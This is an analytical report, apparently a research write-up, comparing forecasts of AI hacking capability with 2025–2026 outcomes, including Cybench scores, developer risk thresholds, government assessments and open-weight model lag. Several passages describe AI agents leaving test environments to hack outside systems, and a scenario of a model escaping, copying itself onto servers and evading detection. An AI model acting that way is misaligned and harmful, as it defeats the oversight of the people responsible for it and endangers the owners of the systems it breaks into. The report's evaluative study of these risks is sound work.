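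The second reason makes it harder to say what respondents got wrong. They were predicting the best published score, so someone who believed that models would privately reach 80% could still have answered 62%. There was some basis for expecting scores to stay unpublished, since as late as May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. That expectation proved wrong because Anthropic published its scores.

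Respondents pointed out that many developers worked hard to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified and that Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. Their beliefs about what companies wanted to show the public therefore raised the coding forecast, but lowered the hacking forecast.

The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting point for Cybench. They listed the best score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would give 72% if added to 45%, so the wrong starting point could explain about half of the miss.

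The 82% result is slightly uncertain too. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up. On all 40 tasks, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%. The median forecast was well below both.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained the actual score of 82%, compared with 87% of the 146 ranges for SWE-bench Verified. As a group, respondents were somewhat overconfident about Cybench, but this is only weak evidence that they are generally overconfident, because a single surprising result made dozens of ranges wrong.

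The respondents who forecast Cybench well may have had no special insight into hacking, since someone who predicts fast progress on every benchmark will be right about those where progress is fast. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's staff did particularly well on the Cybench question. But their worst forecasts, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, were too high. Cotra also expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark.

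The same question appeared on the public forecasting site Metaculus as *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, where the latest estimate was 82.6%. That is almost exactly right, but only nine people took part, and they may have updated their answers after the high scores came out.

### OpenAI's risk rating

The survey had one other question about hacking. OpenAI rated each model's cybersecurity risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and respondents gave a median 60% chance that some OpenAI model would reach Medium by the end of 2025.

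Accounts of the starting level differ. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o1-preview was already at Medium, in which case the survey question would have been settled before anyone answered it. But OpenAI (2024) rated the model Low for cybersecurity in its own system card, and Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The survey write-up appears to have swapped the two ratings. OpenAI's test results fit the Low rating. With 12 attempts at each task, o1-preview solved no university-level contest tasks and 2.5% of professional ones, and its final version solved 7.3% of the professional tasks.

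On February 25, 2025, five weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI gave a Medium cybersecurity rating to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) noted that no earlier model had reached that level, and OpenAI had rated o3-mini Low. Deep research solved 70% of OpenAI's professional contest tasks, according to Binksmith and colleagues, although it may have found published solutions to some of them online.

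Respondents thought the event was more likely than not, and it happened so soon that their 60% estimate looks cautious in hindsight. But events with a 60% chance should happen most of the time, so one event can't show whether the estimate was poor. Forecasters would need many similar questions to find out whether they were too cautious. The rating reflected the judgement of OpenAI's advisers as well as the model's test scores.

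The survey did not ask when a model would reach OpenAI's High or Critical rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, so later ratings are on a different scale. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Its announcement lists benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. It does not mention hacking, although the hacking benchmark Cybench was the one respondents had most underestimated the year before.

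### The AI 2027 security forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, supplied the scenario's figures for hacking. These are the ones for OpenBrain:

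| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | Not given | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | Not given | 400 hours |

Dean began by fitting an S-curve to Cybench scores. A rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Another sixfold rise would give odds of 24:1, or 96%, so the 100% figure for December 2026 is close to what a simple curve would predict.

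Dean then turned the scores into a time horizon. The fastest human team took about 25 hours on Cybench's longest task. Contest tasks are more clearly defined than real hacking jobs, so he assumed that a model able to solve every contest task of a given length could do about half of the real jobs of that length. Contest tasks also always have a solution, whereas he assumed that a team on a real job would have to try about five approaches before one worked, so he divided the 25 hours by five. This gave a horizon of five hours when Cybench scores reached 100%.

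The factor of five was a guess. If a team usually needed only three tries, the same score would imply a horizon of more than eight hours.

Cybench was no use for later dates, because models would already be solving all of it, so Dean linked the horizon to the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. The very high figures for 2027 therefore depend on that forecast, which is much more speculative.

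### Comparing Dean's figures with results

Dean's definitions make his forecast hard to check. It covers the best model a company has internally, which outsiders can't test. The model gets ten tries at each Cybench task and learns after each try whether it was right, but it must not cost more than paying a person to do the work. The time horizon is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a top team of five, rather than one expert, would need.

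Dean's Cybench forecast of 80% for December 2025 was probably too low. The published score was 82%, but he was predicting the score with ten tries and unreleased models included, both of which would raise it. His forecast of 100% in December 2026 was probably late as well, since Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran by February 2026. He was still much closer than the median respondent to AI Digest's survey, though he had about three more months of evidence.

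Dean's time horizons can be compared roughly with Lyptus Research's by assuming that five people work five times as fast as one. Dean's 50 minutes of work by five people then equals a little over four hours for one person, and his curve reaches between five and six hours by February 2026. That falls between Lyptus's two estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex that month, 3.1 and 10.5 hours. The match is weak evidence because Lyptus used benchmark tasks, while Dean had real hacking jobs in mind.

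The growth rates are safer to compare than the horizons. In Dean's forecast, the horizon doubles every 5.2 months in 2025 and every 4.6 months in 2026. AISI's estimate from February 2026 was 4.7 months, and Lyptus's for the period since 2024 was 5.7 months. Dean published his forecast three months before Peters published the first measured trend for hacking, so he could not have based it on a published hacking trend.

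Dean also forecast how far Chinese AI would lag. He expected DeepCent's best model to have a horizon of 12 minutes in December 2025 and 2 hours in December 2026, which would put it about 11 months and then 6 months behind his own curve for OpenBrain. In 2026, the measured lag of the best Chinese open-weight models was 5.7 months in Lyptus's study and six to seven months in Epoch AI's. His forecast for 2026 was about right, but he had expected a wider gap at the end of 2025.

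### Whether the scenario was a year too late

Two passages in the AI 2027 story resemble what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview in April 2026, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the story's timing.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker" by late 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's hacking skill similarly, as a by-product of general improvements. FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to AI 2027, so they are not neutral judges, but the resemblance is clear from the text. If Mythos Preview corresponds to Agent-1, the scenario was a few months early.

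The second passage is set in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if a newer model, Agent-2, escaped, it could break into AI servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. If Mythos Preview corresponds to Agent-2, the scenario's date was nine months too late. But FutureSearch judged that Mythos Preview had not reached Agent-2's level. Later models have done part of what the passage describes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

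Dean's figures allow a more exact check. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, in six of ten attempts. The date at which Dean's curve reaches that level depends on how long a team of five would need:

| Time for a team of five | Date on Dean's curve | Delay after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (the work divides perfectly) | November 2026 | 7 months |
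| 10 hours | February 2027 | 10 months |
| 20 hours (a team is no faster than one person) | April 2027 | 12 months |

On this test, the forecast was a full year late only if four extra experts would have saved no time. It was more plausibly seven to ten months late, and perhaps less, because succeeding on one weakly defended network is easier than meeting Dean's standard.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario a couple of months before the Mythos Preview announcement. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Coding was one of the slower areas. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. The group judged that models were very strong at helping people hack but that their ability to hack on their own was unclear. That was a fair reading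 of the public evidence at the time, but it became outdated in April.

### Expert panels on coding ability

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions). Its panel has answered questions about METR's software time horizon, which are relevant because coding and hacking horizons have grown at similar rates.

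Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

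Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months for the same measure would have given about six hours by the end of the year. The experts may have expected progress to slow or given more weight to METR's older trend. Either way, they predicted slower growth than recent results suggested, as the AI Digest respondents had with Cybench.

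The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower.

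Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were also too low, although her forecasts for 2025 had been too high. She predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, roughly in line with its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by November.

### Forecasts of attacks and damage

Other questions were about what people would do with AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by a US research organisation, asked whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that seriously disrupted vital services, such as electricity or hospitals, in a G20 country before July 1, 2026. The question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. Their final combined estimate was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

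The absence of such an attack supports a low estimate, but it can't show that 4% was better than, say, 20%. If the true chance had been 20%, there would still have been no attack four times out of five. The 4% estimate was also the last one before the deadline, when little time remained for an attack.

The answer to the question is also weak evidence about models' hacking skill. A "yes" required someone to use AI for a disruptive attack, investigators to detect the use of AI, and a credible organisation to link the attack to a state. Spying did not count unless it disrupted services. That excluded campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Models could therefore have become much better at hacking while the correct answer remained "no".

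The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made conditional forecasts of cybercrime, for which the outcomes are not yet known. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's predictions for losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025:

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
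| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but even the rapid-progress forecast implies average growth of about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031. Growth often slows as a total gets larger, so the forecast may prove correct, but it is modest for a world in which AI can match the best people at most work. Many panel members expected fraud, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to be a main cause of the losses, so the totals will be a poor measure of how well AI can break into computers.

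The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The causes they mentioned most often included cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

GovAI, an AI policy research group, studied a narrower danger, computer worms that destroy data as they copy themselves from machine to machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reported a pilot survey of security experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Respondents considered a scenario in which an AI model that anyone could download, and that had no safeguards, let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the exceptionally powerful exploits such worms need, each working alone for three months.

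Under those conditions, the median estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a world where AI stopped improving. Expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti treat these as order-of-magnitude estimates because the sample was so small. They don't think any widely available model has met the conditions yet, so the estimates remain untested.

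The median expert predicted that AI would reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when models were still weak at exploit development, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They can't rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would already reach that level. If such a model appeared in 2027 and did reach it, the median superforecaster's prediction would be two years too late and the median expert's four years too late.

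### Which way the errors ran

The comparison below covers the forecasts with the clearest outcomes. It includes coding forecasts to show whether people misjudged hacking alone or AI in general.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, Cybench | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| Statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 66% in January 2026 | 82% | Too low |
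| Dean, Cybench | 80% in December 2025 | At least about 80% | Small, probably too low |
| Dean, Cybench | 100% in December 2026 | All 35 tasks tested, by February 2026 | Probably late |
| AI Digest survey, OpenAI's cyber rating | 60% chance of Medium in 2025 | Reached in February 2025 | Right side of even odds |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, disruptive state attack | 4% chance by July 2026 | Did not happen | Right side of even odds |
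| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 80% software horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |

In 2025, forecasters overestimated AI's coding ability and underestimated its hacking ability, which suggests that they thought hacking was a harder or more closely guarded skill than it was. In 2026, those who forecast coding and general ability mostly underestimated both. This fits a speed-up across many skills, which forecasters missed because they relied on older trends or expected recent ones to slow down.

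The hacking forecasts in the table cover only three separate outcomes: the Cybench score, OpenAI's rating and the state attack. The four Cybench forecasts all concern the same 40 tasks, so they are not independent evidence. Three of them depend on the score of Opus 4.5, which came out about five weeks before the end of 2025. If Anthropic had released it in January 2026 instead, the AI Digest median would have looked more accurate, even though the technology would have been the same.

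None of the forecasts with a known outcome was about exploit development, the skill that improved most suddenly in April 2026. The GovAI survey came closest to that topic, and its respondents expected the level of skill they were asked about to be at least three years away.

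## Warnings from governments and AI developers

Governments and AI developers can base forecasts on evidence that private forecasters lack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws on classified intelligence, and developers test models before the public hears of them. In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would probably not run advanced attacks by itself before 2027. That forecast now looks too cautious, although no publicly known case clearly disproves it. Developers' warnings about their own models mostly proved correct, but they gave only weeks or a few months of notice.

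### The British assessments

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. The agency expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for instance by writing convincing emails, and less with technical work. Its table of expected gains rises from "minimal" through "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant":

| Attacker's task | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Novices |
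|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |

The NCSC thought that exploit development would continue to rely on human experts in the near term and that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. Public test results from 2024 are consistent with this forecast. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the agency warned that one could affect the development of zero-day exploits. It correctly identified what would make its forecast fail but did not estimate when that might happen.

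The NCSC published the second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027", and that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. It also said that technical surprise was likely.

UK intelligence assessments use a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The NCSC therefore gave full automation a chance of about three in ten.

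The agency was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027. That forecast has held up well. In autumn 2026, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which involved only known vulnerabilities.

### Whether attacks have become fully automated

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives more detail on the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the operation. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude carried out successive stages of the attack and made decisions as it went, including how to move through networks. The NCSC's first assessment had expected minimal gains in that kind of work until January 2026, which was an underestimate for at least one attacker.

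In 2026, AI developers also disclosed incidents in which their agents left test environments and hacked outside systems, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

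The consultancy Booz Allen considers the matter settled. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) declares that autonomous offensive hacking "has arrived", citing the spying campaign, the Hugging Face break-in and an August attack on government organisations in an unnamed Asian country. But each public case lacks something that the NCSC's wording seems to require:

| Case | Fully automated? | Advanced? | Real attacker? |
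|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, reported November 2025 | No, people made some decisions | Disputable | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, it used several zero-days | No, an accident during a test |
| Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Reported as automated | Unclear | Yes |
| AISI's Zero Energy range, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, the network was hardened | No, a simulation |

The term "fully automated" is hard to apply because people may supervise an attack without being needed. Humans did 10% to 20% of the work in the spies' attack, but an outsider can't tell whether the AI would have failed without them or the spies just wanted to keep control. Their involvement therefore doesn't show that skilled people *need* to be involved, as the NCSC wrote they would.

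An attack could be called "advanced" because of its methods, its target or the damage it does. The spying campaign's methods look ordinary, since it relied largely on freely available security tools, yet it succeeded against governments. Guru and colleagues found that it used 30 kinds of attack technique, and that several low-risk attackers used at least as many. They think the campaign stood out because of how the group had set up an AI agent to link the techniques together.

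Even the deadline is ambiguous, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

The forecast was wrong about what AI can do, since models have broken into a real company and a hardened simulated network with no skilled person guiding them. It is still unclear whether the forecast is right about what attackers do, because no public report clearly describes a malicious group running an advanced attack with no human involvement. Such an attack could have gone unrecognised. Anthropic could study the spying campaign through its own records of how the group used Claude, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such records with a developer.

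If the forecast proves wrong on both readings, the error will be modest, because the forecast still gave full automation a three in ten chance.

### What attackers used AI for

Most attackers whom Anthropic caught were still using AI for preparation. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. In 69% of them, the user sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware. In only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, the user used AI to move between machines inside a network. This broadly matches the NCSC's expectation that people would stay in charge of the later stages.

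The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The 54 accounts that used AI inside networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

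The sample covers only Claude users whom Anthropic noticed. It ends in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether that model's successors changed how attackers work.

### OpenAI's "High" level

Developers' danger thresholds are a more direct kind of forecast, because a company commits in advance to treating a certain level of skill as dangerous. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, one step below "Critical", applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. According to OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model could qualify by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

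Two months earlier, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI had also counted a model as High if it could meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Helping is easier than automating, so a model could be High under the December wording but not the February one.

OpenAI's first warning came in November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company rated that model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On December 10 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

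The December warning rested partly on capture-the-flag scores, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Cybench scores took a year to rise as much, measured in log-odds, the scale used above to fit an S-curve to Cybench. The three-month rise was about 2.1 on that scale. Some of the gain may have come from longer working sessions, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to keep working when a task exceeds the amount of text it can hold at once.

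OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. On February 5, 2026, the company began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It was the first model to meet the minimum results OpenAI had set on three tests: professional contest tasks, CVE-Bench and the company's own simulated networks. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

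Contest scores, the evidence OpenAI had cited in December, contributed little to the change, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on them. The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex, so small differences on this test mean little.

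Other results were weaker. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. The model scored 72% on Irregular's tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex's 75%.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but was applying that level as a precaution because it could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made a stronger claim in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A forecaster who relied on Altman's post alone would have recorded the model as having reached High, which OpenAI had not established.

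Even as a precaution, the rating was a useful warning. It came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the December post almost four months before. Neither gave a date for when models would write exploits reliably, but both showed the public that a leading developer thought models were close to dangerous hacking skill.

### "Critical" and Google's alert thresholds

OpenAI gave much less notice of the next level, Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, so the post was more a prompt report of test results than a forecast.

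OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI released the model on September 3. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, so the warning probably pushed back the public release date that forecasters were trying to predict.

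The meaning of "hardened" is as debatable as that of "advanced". OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many hardened real-world systems. Irregular found that Astra solved none of its hardest challenges, but this does not rule out Astra meeting OpenAI's definition, since a system can be hardened without being among the hardest to attack.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a model sets off the alert before it or a successor becomes dangerous. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, published roughly ten months before Mythos Preview, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months.

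The alert may have been early as a forecast about Google's own models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 12 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in the spring of 2026. However, the framework is about how much a model helps attackers, and exploit tests only partly measure that.

### How much notice the warnings gave

On June 22, 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. In October, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.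 The warning's timing was about right, but it was easier to make than the earlier warnings because Mythos Preview had been in use for more than two months.

| Warning | Date | What followed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold passed | Mid-2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI: High expected soon | November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | 2 to 3 months |
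| OpenAI: each new model could be High | December 10, 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | 8 weeks |
| Five Eyes: threats months away | June 22, 2026 | Marked rise in attacks from September | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI: can't rule out Critical | August 7, 2026 | Astra released on September 3 | 27 days |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.3 skilled at hacking | August 14, 2026 | Planned release of the weights | 2 weeks |

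In the last row, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do safety work. Every notice period in the table except Google's is shorter than the 135 days Anthropic may take to publish a flaw it has reported. An organisation that started looking for flaws only when it heard one of these warnings could still have been fixing them when the event happened.

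### Anthropic's forecast of wide availability

On May 22, 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 22, 2026 and May 22, 2027. Whether they were right depends on whether a model with safeguards counts.

If it does, the forecast was far too slow. Six days after it was made, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 18 days after the forecast. According to Fortune, Anthropic said that the model was more capable than any it had previously made generally available, and that it had extensively tested the safeguards against attempts to get round them.

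But Cheng and colleagues forecast a world in which writing exploits takes much less expertise, which Fable 5's safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic still restricted the less guarded Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, and US export controls made it unavailable even to them for a time, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On this reading, the forecast will come true when someone releases a model this capable without effective safeguards. It will most likely be an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

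### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skill of the best closed ones:

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
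| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI got its range from two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because AISI has few simulated networks. The US government's CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6.

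The open-weight models were cheaper for the same work. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

A lag of 4 to 7 months suggests that an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In April, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor similarly estimated that open-weight models would catch up in "something like six months", in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was already too late to confine the skill to well-meaning users.

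The lag is a poor guide here, because every estimate in the table compares open-weight models with closed ones from before the jump in exploit development. AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. By Epoch AI's estimate, the earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level only around November. If open-weight developers stay 4 to 7 months behind that older trend, they will get there between March and June 2027:

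| Assumption | Open-weight model matches Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| The lag stays at 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Open-weight models follow the older trend | March to June 2027 |

Epoch AI's interval for the size of the jump was 3 to 13 months, which widens the second range to between November 2026 and December 2027.

Evidence from the summer and autumn fits the later dates better. In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits.

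GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically on security tasks, which Beren Millidge had expected would bring open-weight models to Mythos Preview's level within about a year. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although safeguards may have lowered Fable 5's score. GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a lag that would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

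An average over many tests can hide what a determined user can do with a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment differs too much from Anthropic's Firefox test to compare its results directly with Opus 4.6's two exploits, and GLM-5.3 had the fixes to work from. But an open-weight model wrote working browser exploits about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at a price many criminals could afford.
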